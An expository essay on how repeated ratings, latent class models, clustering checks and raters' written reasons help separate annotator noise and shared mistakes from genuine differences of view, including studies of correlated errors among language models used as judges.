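Researchers can also use repeated ratings to correct the scores of machine-learning models. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) objected that developers tested classifiers of toxic comments against majority labels, as if nobody disagreed with the majority. They wanted to measure how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions, without counting slips or passing moods as disagreement.

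They define a rater's primary label as the one that the rater would give most often after labeling the same item many times, attentively and with no memory of earlier answers. Let f be the probability that a given label differs from the rater's primary label. With two possible labels, a rater disagrees with themselves when exactly one of two labels is flipped, so the self-disagreement rate is

r = 2f(1 − f)

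Solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If a share q of the labels are yes, the share of raters whose primary label is yes is

q* = (q − f) / (1 − 2f)

In the 70-to-30 example, wavering raters disagree with themselves 42% of the time. This gives f = 0.3 and q* = 1, so every rater's primary label is yes. Raters with fixed answers have f = 0, so the split stays at 70 to 30.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. The dataset included 100,696 repeated labels, too few to estimate f for each comment separately, so they grouped comments by how the raters had split. Where between 55% and 60% of labels were "toxic", raters disagreed with themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives f = 0.176. Correcting a 60–40 split in this group changes it to about 65–35.

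They then calculated the best score any classifier could get, using an imaginary one that always gives the majority label. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. The imaginary classifier gets a perfect 1.0 against majority labels but 0.697 against individual raters' labels, and correcting for noise raises this only to 0.734. A real classifier built with a popular design of the time fell from 0.973 to 0.726. These models are now old, but the limit comes from the raters' labels, so a better model would not have exceeded it.

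To check the correction, Gordon and colleagues found 2,662 cases in which someone had labeled the same comment at least three times, and treated the person's most common answer as their primary label. The correction brought the imaginary classifier's ROC AUC 35.5% closer to the value based on these answers, and its accuracy 27.4% closer, so most of the error remained.

One likely reason is that the method assigns the same f to every rater in a group of comments. In the earlier example, half of the raters always say yes and the other half flip a coin. The self-disagreement rate is 25%, which gives f = 0.146 and q* = 0.85. The method would therefore estimate that 15% of raters have "no" as their primary label, although none do. Gordon and colleagues accept that the correction may not reduce noise when raters differ in this way.

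For datasets without repeats, they estimated f by predicting each rater's labels from the patterns in other raters' labels and counting the failures. This is a poor substitute for repeated ratings. On a set of web pages labeled for adult content, where they could compare the two methods, the average f was 0.226 from the predictions and 0.054 from the repeats.

A primary label also doesn't show how strongly a rater favors it. Someone who would call a comment toxic 51% of the time counts the same as someone who would always do so. Gordon and colleagues mention a fact checker who changes an answer after focusing on a different part of an article. The checker has made no mistake and might accept either label.

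### One expert's changing labels

A rater can be consistent about one part of a task and inconsistent about another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions in the story, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert annotated each myth three times, five weeks to ten months apart.

The expert put the boundaries in much the same places each time, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but often changed the labels, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had written the scheme, so unfamiliar categories can't explain the changes. In two of the myths, the expert started the same function one step earlier or later in another run about twice as often as chance would produce. The disagreement deconvolution treats each changed label as an independent flip, so it would miss this pattern.

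Shvets also gave the task to three language models. Their labels were more stable, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85, and there was no consistent gap in stability between boundaries and labels. Shvets suggests that if an annotation presented as human has equally stable boundaries and labels, it may have come from a model. That is a lot to conclude from one person, as Shvets acknowledges in the limitations section. The models also repeated the task almost immediately, while the expert waited for weeks or months. The experiment does show that even the person who wrote a labeling scheme may not reproduce their own labels.

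### Memory and the interval between ratings

If raters remember their earlier answers, they will look more consistent than they are. Suppose that they remember and repeat their answers to a share m of the items. Their apparent self-agreement is then

m + (1 − m)W

If the wavering raters in the 70-to-30 example remembered half of the items, their self-agreement would rise from 58% to 79%. Agreement between raters would still be 58%, so memory alone would create a gap of 21 points.

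Many projects run this risk. Abercrombie and colleagues found that most of the papers in their review collected repeat labels in the same session as the originals, and more than a quarter did not give enough information to work out the interval. Two papers compared intervals, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from one week to a month, and both found that self-agreement fell as the interval grew. In the hate speech experiment, self-agreement did not fall further between two and eight weeks, though few raters waited that long. Two weeks is therefore a reasonable interval, but little evidence supports it.

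Changing how a repeated item looks may also make it harder to recognize. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters compared pairs of responses, then saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the two responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on three five-point scales. Unlike an exact repeat, reversing the order also shows whether a rater's judgment depends on which response comes first.

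### Telling a change of mind from noise

A longer interval between ratings gives raters more time to change their minds or get better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to identify social influence techniques in dialogues. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again.

The psychologists and communication experts listed an average of 2.28 consequences of the influence in the first round and 3.27 in the last. The average for adolescents, parents and teachers hardly changed, from 2.45 to 2.51. Random noise would have added about as many consequences as it removed, so the experts' increase suggests that they learned to notice more, or at least to write more down. Counting all their changes as noise would penalize them for learning. Agreement between raters on the techniques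 also hardly changed, with an alpha of 0.319 before and 0.327 after, so the learning did not make their labels noticeably more alike.

When there are two possible labels, a third rating helps to separate noise from a change of mind. If a rater's labels vary independently around a fixed probability and one of the three differs from the other two, the odd label is equally likely to be the first, second or third. If the rater changes their mind only once, the odd label is never the second. So if the second label is the odd one in far fewer than a third of such cases, some raters probably changed their minds.

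### How many repeats, and of which items

We can learn little about one rater's view of one item from a few repeats. A rater with a 0.7 chance of saying yes will say yes five times in a row 17% of the time, and will probably remember the comment by the fifth viewing. Projects therefore have to pool repeats across raters and items. We would need about 140 independent repeated labels to distinguish a self-agreement rate of 74.2% from a between-rater rate of 66.7% at two standard errors, assuming we knew the between-rater rate exactly. Repeats from the same few raters are not independent, so a real project would need more.

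Repeated ratings are a poor way to make an item's average more precise. In the artwork ratings, the average from ten raters has an error variance of about 8.2% of the total variance of a single rating. Asking the same ten people again lowers it to 7.1%, while asking ten new people lowers it to 4.1%. A project that wants both precise averages and an estimate of within-rater noise can spend most of its budget on new raters and have raters repeat only a small sample of the items.

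The ratings to be repeated should be chosen at random. Suppose every rater has a 0.7 chance of saying yes each time, and a project asks only those who said no to look again. Then 70% of them will now say yes. They would seem to have corrected a mistake, but 30% of those who first said yes would also have switched if the project had asked them again.

### Errors that repeat

*Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* recounts a point from Kahneman and colleagues that, for questions with a correct answer, noise implies error but a lack of noise doesn't imply a lack of error. A rater will repeat the same wrong label if they always take sarcasm literally, excuse every insult aimed at a group they dislike, or carelessly give long comments a default label. If 30% of raters always say no to a comment for any of these reasons and the rest always say yes, self-agreement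 is 100% and the gap between self-agreement and agreement between raters is 42 points. Both figures would be the same if the 30% had a considered view.

In a real example, Leder and colleagues told the other half of the women in their experiment to ignore their own taste and rate how much other people in general would like each artwork. That question has something close to a correct answer, the average opinion. Yet the rater-by-item interaction made up 38.2% of the variance, compared with 46.5% for the women who rated by their own taste, and Hönekopp's index fell only from 0.74 to 0.68. Some of the women may have pictured different "other people", and some may have assumed that others share their taste. Whatever the reason, they gave stable and conflicting answers to a question that was not about their own taste.

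## Why poor fit and stable groups do not settle the question

When a single-truth model fits badly and the raters fall into lasting groups, the groups may hold different views, or one group may share a mistake that produces the same labels. Collecting more data doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because both can give every possible pattern of labels the same probability.

### Three explanations of one table

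Suppose that two groups of raters mark comments as offensive or not offensive. Each group has its own answer key, which its members report with independent errors. Both keys mark half of the comments offensive, and they agree on 75% of them:

| | Group 2's key: offensive | Group 2's key: not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's key: offensive | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Group 1's key: not offensive | 12.5% | 37.5% |

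The keys could differ because of pluralism. All the raters understand sarcasm, but Group 1 judges a comment by what the writer meant, while Group 2 judges it by the wording alone because they think people are responsible for their words. The two standards give different answers for a quarter of the comments, and neither answer is an error.

Alternatively, there could be one truth and a mistake shared by one group. Everyone accepts that only the writer's meaning matters, and Group 1 judges it correctly. Group 2 takes sarcasm literally, so it misses some insults and reads some friendly jokes as insults. Its key is wrong on the same quarter of the comments.

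Or both groups could be using imperfect cues to one truth, such as whether the comment hurt the person who received it. Group 1 infers this from the tone and Group 2 from the wording. If each cue is right with probability p, independently of the other, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 0.75 when p is about 0.854, so each cue is right about 85% of the time.

To find the probability of any pattern of labels on a comment, let u and v be the comment's entries in the two keys. Then

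P(labels) = Σ_u Σ_v P(u, v) × P(Group 1's labels | u) × P(Group 2's labels | v)

All three explanations give the same chance that a rater misreports their group's key and the same values of P(u, v), shown in the table above. For the four raters in the earlier covariance example, they therefore give the same probability for each of the sixteen response patterns. For example, Group 1's two members both say "offensive" while Group 2's two members both say "not offensive" on 7.9% of comments under all three. So the likelihood, the information criteria, the eigenvalues and the posterior predictive checks are also the same.

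The explanations still have different consequences. If Group 1's raters report their key correctly 90% of the time and Group 2's raters 80% of the time, we get:

| | Pluralism | Shared mistake | Two cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in Group 1 | 90%, by its own standard | 90% | 78% |
| Accuracy in Group 2 | 80%, by its own standard | 65% | 71% |
| Suitable training target | Both keys | Group 1's key | The shared answer where the keys agree, undecided elsewhere |

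We could also swap the roles, so that Group 2 knows the truth and Group 1 makes the mistake. With independent cues, the labels determine only the product of the two groups' edges, which is 0.5 here. We therefore can't work out each group's edge separately, just as we can't with two raters.

Adding a third group can sometimes rule out independent cues. Suppose Group 1's key correlates at 0.5 with each of the other two keys, which correlate at 0.2 with each other. The calculation for three raters then gives Group 1 a squared edge of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25, which is impossible because an edge can't exceed 1. But pluralism and shared mistakes remain possible, since either can produce any relationship between the keys.

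Poor fit makes both pluralism and a shared mistake more probable. Suppose that before seeing the labels we gave a 60% probability to one truth with independent errors, 20% to pluralism and 20% to a shared mistake. If the labels rule out independent errors but don't favor either of the other two explanations, those rise to 50% each.

### The same problem in medical testing

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have faced this problem for decades because they often have no perfect test to use as a standard. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (a 2024 simulation study) explains that tests might err together because they measure the same biomarker or because they all work better on severe cases. Researchers therefore add terms for dependence to the single-truth model and have to choose what form the dependence takes.

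Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, identify two influential choices of model. A Gaussian random-effects model gives each patient a hidden quantity that shifts all the test results together. A finite mixture model divides patients into groups, such as clear cases that every test classifies correctly and harder cases on which the tests err independently.

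Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence between tests can bias estimates of the tests' accuracy and of how common the disease is. With only a few tests, likelihood comparisons and other checks may not reveal which form is right, because two models can fit about equally well but imply different accuracies. They supported this with results for very large samples, so testing more patients is not a general solution. It is "generally nearly impossible to distinguish between competing models", according to a National Institutes of Health summary of their work.

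Part of the difficulty is that a model that lets tests err together can have more parameters than the data can determine. With three yes-or-no tests, the model with independent errors has seven parameters, as many as there are free frequencies in the data. Letting one pair of tests err together, by different amounts in sick and healthy patients, raises the number of parameters to nine. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that the data then contain too little information for a unique estimate. Four tests provide 15 free frequencies, but letting every pair err together in this way would require 21 parameters.

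Researchers may not know whether dependence exists. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that it could occur among sick patients, healthy patients or both. The 2024 simulation study recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to specify the dependence in advance, where possible. For human raters, this would mean knowing what information they used and where they learned to interpret it.

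### Language models that err together

Language models now often serve as raters, and they provide some of the clearest evidence of shared error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

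Random picking underestimates how often independent mistakes match, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 60% of mistaken models independently chose one wrong answer and 20% chose each of the other two, two mistaken models would agree 44% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked at random. A tempting answer can also make people agree without sharing an opinion.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to share more errors. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even after the analysis allowed for those similarities. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. These questions had official answers, so the two models' agreement is hardly evidence of an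 alternative truth.

Shared errors also appear when models judge each other's work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared six leading models with five smaller open-weight ones on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one response in each pair as preferred. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.44 among the leading models, 0.20 among the smaller ones, and 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller one.

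A method that looks for groups could easily find two here, the leading models and the smaller ones. But the leading models matched the benchmark's answers 89% of the time and the smaller ones 66%, so the groups reflect ability and shared errors rather than two equally valid standards. Adjusting for item difficulty, measured using the smaller models, left the average correlation between leading models almost unchanged, so difficulty measured this way doesn't explain their agreement.

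Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation ρ between two models' errors was 0.391. The usual formula for the effective number of independent votes among k judges gives

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

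All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. A majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in simulations where the models had the same error rates but voted independently. Differences in question difficulty explained 7% of this gap, or 13.5% with a finer measure. Across Kohli's datasets, Dawid–Skene and other established ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

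Some of these "errors" may be defensible. Kohli deliberately included questions that divided people, and about half of the models' shared wrong answers came from choosing "contradiction" too often. The models may have misunderstood the sentences or used a broader definition of contradiction than most people did, and the correlation would be the same in both cases.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automated judge and finds that the two often err in the same places. Possible reasons include literal reading, unstated conventions, similar training, reluctance to give top scores and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference labels, but the paper concludes that "our data cannot tell them apart".

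### Groups that reappear in new samples

A group of raters can be stable in several senses. It may reappear in a new sample of raters, its members may stay together when they label again months later, or membership in it may predict who will disagree about new items. These are separate findings that rule out different explanations.

Researchers often check for the first kind of stability when deciding how many groups to report. They repeatedly draw samples, apply a clustering method to each, and see whether the groups match. One such method, k-means, chooses k centers that minimize the average squared distance from each point to its nearest center. If splitting raters into three groups gives different groups in every sample but splitting them into two always gives the same ones, the researcher reports two groups.

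*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) shows that a clustering method can be stable even when the groups it finds are not real. The paper defines instability as the expected difference between the groupings from two independent samples, and studies what happens as the samples grow. If one grouping is uniquely best by the method's own criterion, the method will find that grouping every time when the samples are large, and so will be stable.

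Their simplest example has no groups. Points lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and k-means divides the line into k equal parts. This is the unique best solution for every k, so the method is stable with enough data. If the points are raters arranged from lenient to strict, k-means with k = 2 will always find a "lenient" half and a "strict" half. Raters at 0.49 and 0.51 will usually end up in different groups even though they label almost identically.

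A small difference in group sizes can also make a false group stable. Suppose half of the raters have severities spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the other half between 12 and 16. If we ask k-means for three groups, it has to split one of the two real groups. Both splits fit equally well, so the result varies between samples. But if the stricter group (12 to 16) contains even slightly more than half of the raters, say 51%, splitting that group is always best in large enough samples, and the same false third group keeps appearing.

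These results assume unlimited data and a version of k-means that always finds the best solution. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) explains that results with real data can be more informative. Even when the differences between samples shrink to zero for every k, they may shrink faster for some values of k than for others. The ordinary algorithm can also get stuck in different solutions. If the data contain two well-separated groups and the starting points are chosen suitably, the algorithm finds both groups when k is 2. When k is 3, it splits one group about half of the time and the other group the rest of the time, and this variation shows that three is too many.

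Instability is therefore useful evidence against a proposed number of groups, while stability is weaker evidence for it. If well-separated groups exist, k-means tends to be stable both when k is correct and when it is too small. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) constructed stable groupings whose boundaries run through dense clusters of points, though von Luxburg considers such cases artificial and expects them to be rare. A researcher can run the same check on simulated raters who differ only in severity. If the simulated groups are just as stable as the real ones, stability gives no reason to think that the real raters differ in anything but severity.

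### One skewed population, several classes

Mixture models can create extra groups when their assumptions about the members of each group are wrong. This can happen even though, unlike k-means, they compare how well different numbers of groups fit the data.

In 2003, Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed that growth mixture models can split a single population into several classes. These models group people by how they change over time, and they usually assume that the measurements in each class follow a bell curve. Bauer and Curran simulated one population with skewed measurements, and the usual fit statistics favored several classes. A skewed distribution has a peak on one side and a long tail on the other, so two bell curves fit it better than one, with one covering the peak and the other the tail.

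The same could happen with raters' average scores for offensiveness. If most raters give low averages and the rest trail off gradually toward high ones, fitting a mixture of bell curves may produce an "ordinary" class and a "sensitive" class. Both classes would probably appear again in a new sample, since it would be skewed too. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* explains that researchers use these mixtures both to find real groups and to approximate oddly shaped distributions. They use the same fit statistics for both purposes, but the classes are worth interpreting only if they are real groups.

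Muthén's *Non-Normal Growth Mixture Modeling* gives the example of a similar argument doctors once had about high blood pressure. Platt thought people with high blood pressure were a separate group with a disease, while Pickering thought they were the upper end of a skewed distribution.

Muthén, in *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, replied to Bauer and Curran that better tests can detect some false classes. A mixture of two bell curves often can't reproduce strong skewness, so one test compares the skewness of the data with that of data simulated from the fitted mixture. On data like Bauer and Curran's, this test rejected the false two-class model in essentially every simulated sample of 600 people and in 67% to 77% of samples of 200. When the skewness was only mild, it had too little power even with 600 people. When the data did come from two classes, a standard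 comparison of one class with two needed about 1,000 people to detect them reliably, unless the model included other information about the people.

Muthén also questions whether it matters if two models fit equally well. A single continuous scale can produce the same covariances between questions as two classes, and Muthén regards the two models as complementary views of the same reality. This view is reasonable if the aim is to describe raters or predict their next labels. The three explanations of the sarcastic comments would also predict the same labels. Muthén's view is less satisfactory when someone has to decide whether to train a system on Group 2's answers or correct them.

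### Groups that last and groups that predict

Stability over time rules out more explanations. Suppose we divide 20 raters into two equal camps based on their labels, then ask them to label the items again several weeks later. If they clicked at random, each would have about an even chance of landing in the same camp again. Fewer than one in 2,000 such studies would have at least 18 raters stay together, even if we count cases where the two camps' names are swapped. So if 18 do stay together, the camps did not come from random clicking, passing moods or chance patterns in the first set of labels.

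Raters may still repeat the same errors and careless defaults, or differ consistently in how severe they are or how they interpret the instructions. Language models set to give their most probable answer are an extreme case, because they will repeat nearly all of their shared errors.

Testing the groups of raters on new items guards against divisions that fit the original data only because someone searched for them. It also makes ambiguity in individual comments a less likely explanation, because such ambiguity would rarely divide raters the same way on unrelated comments. But ambiguous instructions or a misconception could still divide them the same way. For example, raters who took sarcasm literally in the original comments will probably do so in new ones.

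Errors that language models share on one dataset can carry over to others. In Kohli's study, nine models were worth between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes on three sets of language questions and a separate test of preferences. Changing the prompts or making the answers more random made little difference. Hossain and colleagues had more mixed results when they repeated their comparison on a safety dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 still had strongly correlated errors (0.60, compared with 0.56 on RewardBench), but the correlation among three Gemini models fell from 0.42 to 0.32, close to the figure for the smaller models.

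### When one truth fits too well

Conversely, a good fit does not show that everyone shares one standard, because the pool of raters may be too uniform. If a project recruits only people who judge comments by the writer's meaning, a single-truth model can fit well even if many people elsewhere judge by the wording. Removing raters who often disagree with the majority can have the same effect.

A minority may also be too small to detect. A single member looks like a poor rater, so a test needs at least two. If 5% of the population belongs to the minority, the chance that a random pool includes two or more members is 9% with 10 raters, 26% with 20, and 96% with 100. Those members must also label enough of the same items for a test to detect that they agree.

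Groups that disagree about only a few items are also hard to detect because their disagreement barely changes the covariance between raters. Suppose that two large camps disagree about 2% of comments, all concerning one religious group. In the earlier example with four raters, this would lower the covariance between raters from different camps from 0.48 to 0.46. Two such raters would need to label more than 8,000 of the same comments for the drop to equal two standard errors. The model's overall fit would look excellent, but the model might be wrong about every comment that the religious group cares about.

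Similarly, a low average correlation does not guarantee that judges are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as majority votes became less reliable.

### Predictions that differ

The best defense of the tests is that nobody has to use the labels alone. The explanations for a stable division make different predictions once researchers add information from outside the table or change the task:

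| What researchers add | Shared mistake | Ambiguous task | Careless group | Different views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions about disputed items | One group gets them wrong | Groups report different readings | One group guesses or uses a default | Both groups get them right |
| Relevant facts, for randomly chosen raters | The mistaken group changes its labels | Little change, unless the facts settle the reading | Little change | Little change |
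| Clearer instructions, for randomly chosen raters | Little change | The gap shrinks | Little change | The gap remains |
| Rewards for careful reading, for randomly chosen raters | Little change | Little change | The gap shrinks | The gap remains |
| Labels from people with relevant expertise | Experts side with one group | Experts also split until someone clarifies the task | Experts side with the attentive group | Experts also split |

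Knowing even a few true answers can help. In a follow-up to their 2004 paper, Albert and Dodd studied cases where a perfect test is available for some of the patients. According to the National Institutes of Health, even a small percentage was enough to make the accuracy estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. With the sarcastic comments, 40 randomly chosen known answers would include about ten on which the groups' keys differ. If Group 2 shares a mistake, Group 1's key is right on all ten, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening if both groups use independent cues.

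The known answers have to be ones that both groups accept. If researchers base the answers on what the writer meant, Group 1 will score higher even if pluralism is true, because the researchers have adopted its standard. They would do better to ask Group 2 what the writer meant. Raters who misunderstood the sarcasm will get this wrong, while raters who judge by the wording on principle will get it right and still call the comment offensive.

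Experiments that randomize instructions need similar care. Telling everyone to "judge only the writer's intention" would make the labels agree even if the raters' opinions differed, because they would all be following the same rule. Better instructions supply the missing context or say what the labels are for, without choosing between the two standards. Randomly assigning raters to the old or new instructions keeps the two sets from differing systematically in other ways.

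Researchers can also predict, before looking at the labels, who will belong to each group and which items will divide them. Muthén recommends testing classes against their expected causes and consequences. In research on depression, for example, people who responded to a placebo had distinctive changes in brain function early in treatment, which supports treating them as a real group. But Muthén warns that an outcome that becomes more common along a continuous scale will also differ between a "high" and a "low" class. Predicting that strict raters will report more offensive posts is therefore a weak test. A stronger test is to predict that a group will be stricter about mockery of religion and more lenient about mockery of nationality, since a difference in overall severity could not produce both.

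Predictions fixed in advance can also fail, which protects researchers from explanations that merely sound plausible. Hossain and colleagues predicted that models from the same family, or given the same style of prompt, would share more errors. On RewardBench, prompt style made no difference, and the smaller models' errors were slightly less correlated within families than between them. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, errors were more correlated within families, as predicted. Someone who had seen only the UltraFeedback results could easily have concluded that groups of judges correspond to model families.

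## Using raters' reasons to tell error from valid variation

A shared mistake and a different standard can produce the same labels, so some projects also ask raters why they chose a label. Suppose a rater marks "Whatever you say, boss" as not offensive. If the reason is "the writer agrees with the boss", the rater missed the sarcasm. If the reason is "sarcastic, but people may be sarcastic to their boss", the rater understood the comment and has a more tolerant standard.

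### VariErr

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, built a dataset of such reasons using 500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a collection of pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. Four raters, three Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the authors, decided whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They could choose more than one label for a pair, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label they chose, giving 1,933 reasons in total.

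At least a month later (two months, according to Chew and colleagues, who reanalyzed the data), the same four people judged whether each reason made sense for its label. They saw all the reasons for a sentence pair together, including their own, with no names attached.

Several raters can choose the same label for the same sentence pair, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if none of the raters who chose it approved their own reason. Raters failed to approve 221 of their own reasons, or 11%. Counting each label once per sentence pair, the 500 pairs had 878 labels, and 129 of these (15%) were errors. The error rate was 20% for entailment and 25% for contradiction, but only 6% for neutral. With the errors removed, the pairs still averaged 1.5 labels each, so plenty of disagreement remained.

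One sentence pair led to both an error and a lasting disagreement. The first sentence is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the second says that these students will be delighted to see how sad it is. One rater chose contradiction on the grounds that "savor" means to understand, not to enjoy, but rejected that reason in the second round. The label alone would not have revealed this vocabulary mistake. The judges split evenly on the other two labels. Two accepted that savoring implies delight and rejected both reasons for neutral, while the other two did the opposite. Neither side made an obvious mistake, and they seem to differ over how much "can savor" implies.

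### Finding the errors automatically

Collecting and judging the reasons took each rater about 41 hours, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether methods that needed less human work could find the same errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least likely to be an error. The researchers scored the rankings by average precision, which is 100% if all the errors come first and about 15% if the order is random.

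| Method | Average precision | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the labels, flagging those it finds improbable | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4, rating how well each reason supports its label | 31.3% | 46 |
| Number of the four raters who chose the label | 40.8% | 42 |
| Number of approvals from the other raters | 46.5% | 47 |

The best result, 50.4%, came from ranking labels by how many raters chose them and using the small model to break ties. Even the count alone did well, because labels that only one person chose were more often errors. But deleting the 100 labels that the count ranked as most suspicious would remove 42 errors and 58 labels that someone still stood by. The consensus filters discussed earlier also remove labels that raters stand by.

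GPT-4 is an old model, so its score doesn't show how well current models would do. In a later test on the same data, *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) had four open-weight models write their own reasons for each label and then rate those reasons. The best average precision was 26.8%, but these models had less information than GPT-4 because they didn't see the human raters' reasons.

### Two definitions of truth

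Chew and colleagues used VariErr to ask whether the raters were aiming at one truth or at several. Their model describes a rater's tendency to label an item correctly as a sum:

μ_i + β_i + ρ_j + σ_ijt

Here μ_i is the truth about item i, β_i is the item's difficulty, ρ_j is rater j's stable tendency to be right or wrong, and σ_ijt is noise that changes between occasions. To allow for individual truths, they replace μ_i with μ_i + δ_ij, where δ_ij is rater j's lasting difference in interpreting item i. δ_ij is the rater-by-item interaction, which repeated ratings can measure.

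They then define truth in two ways and model the errors under each definition.

Under the "global" definition, an item's true label is the one whose reasons received the most approvals, and any other label is an error. This resembles a majority vote, because a label chosen by more raters has more reasons that can be approved. A label chosen by three raters can receive 12 approvals, but one chosen by a single rater can receive at most 4. With this definition, errors varied more between items (a variance of 0.55) than between raters (0.09).

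Under the "individual" definition, a label is an error if the rater who gave it later rejected their own reason. The result was the reverse, with a variance of 1.41 between raters and almost none between items. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement comes from stable differences between raters. But the model's outcome is how often raters reject their own reasons, not how often they disagree. A rater could reject many of their own reasons because they labeled carelessly in the first round or judged strictly in the second.

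Two other results are partly built into the definitions. Chew and colleagues call an item ambiguous if judges approved reasons for more than one label. Under the global definition, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error, but every such item has at least two labels and only one can match the consensus. Under the individual definition, ambiguous items had 0.68 times the odds of error, which Chew and colleagues interpret as raters finding their own choices on these items coherent. However, when a rater rejects their own reason, the item also becomes less likely to count as ambiguous.

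Chew and colleagues don't measure the model's occasion noise from repeated labels either. For the global definition, they score each label twice, once by whether it matches the consensus and once by a rule that also uses the rater's verdict on their own reason. They treat the two scores as separate trials, although both come from a single act of labeling.

### Testing the case for individual truths

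Their main diagnostic looks at who approves whose reasons. The person who wrote a reason is the labeler and the person evaluating it is the judge. The log odds that judge k approves labeler j's reason on item i are

α + item_i + labeler_j + judge_k + pair_jk

The pair term is positive if a judge approves a particular labeler's reasons more often than the other terms predict. Chew and colleagues expect item variance to dominate if there is a single truth. If there are individual truths, they expect the labeler and pair variances to be much larger than the item variance. The last column below converts their estimates into approval rates, starting from the typical rate of 91%.

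| Source | Variance | Approval rate, one standard deviation below and above average |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.94 | 78% to 96% |
| Labeler | 0.02 | 89% to 92% |
| Judge | 1.16 | 76% to 97% |
| Labeler–judge pair | 0.23 | 86% to 94% |

They conclude that individual truths describe the data better, because judges differ persistently and some pairs of people consistently approve each other's reasons. By their own criterion, however, the data don't fit individual truths, because the item variance is four times the pair variance and about 47 times the labeler variance. The data don't fit a single truth either, because the variance between judges is the largest.

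The judge variance is weak evidence of different truths, because the judge term raises or lowers a person's approval of every reason equally. In one sentence pair, Tommy brings a picture down "on his head", and the raters had to decide whether Tommy hurt his own head. One judge approved all five reasons, which together supported all three labels. Another judge rejected all five, including their own. These judges differ in severity, meaning how good a reason has to be for them to approve it.

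Severity may also explain the large variance between raters under the individual definition. That model can't separate bad labeling from strict judging, because the labeler and the judge are the same person. The diagnostic separates them and shows that judges differ a lot, while labelers hardly differ. The raters who rejected many of their own reasons were therefore probably strict judges.

The pair variance is the most relevant evidence for groups with a shared viewpoint, but it is probably inflated because the model must include people judging their own reasons. Chew and colleagues report 16 labeler–judge pairs and 7,710 judgments. Four people form only 12 pairs in which the judge is not the labeler, and those pairs could have produced at most 5,799 judgments of the 1,933 reasons.

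If people favor their own reasons, those four pairs will stand out even if nobody shares a viewpoint with anyone else. Suppose that judging one's own reason raises the log odds of approval by b. A quarter of the pairs get this bonus, so the variance across pairs is

b² × (1/4) × (3/4) = 0.19b²

This equals 0.23 when b is about 1.1, a value that triples the odds of approval. If raters approved 88% of other people's reasons and 96% of their own, that preference would be enough to explain all of the pair variance. The actual preference is unknown, although raters approved 89% of their own reasons while a majority of the other three approved 83%. Refitting the model to the 12 pairs of different people would show how much of the pair variance remains.

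All these estimates also depend on just four judges. Even if we knew each judge's severity exactly, a 95% interval for the judge variance would run from about 0.4 to 16, assuming severity is normally distributed in the population.

The diagnostic can also miss real differences of opinion. None of the models Chew and colleagues fit includes δ_ij, the term for a rater's own view of a particular item. The pair term will detect these differences if the same people take the same side on many items, but if the sides change from item to item, it averages out and the disputes look like item difficulty. In the "savor" example, judges approved reasons only 6 times out of 16, so the model would treat a clear two-against-two split as a hard item. A large item variance therefore doesn't prove that there is a single truth.

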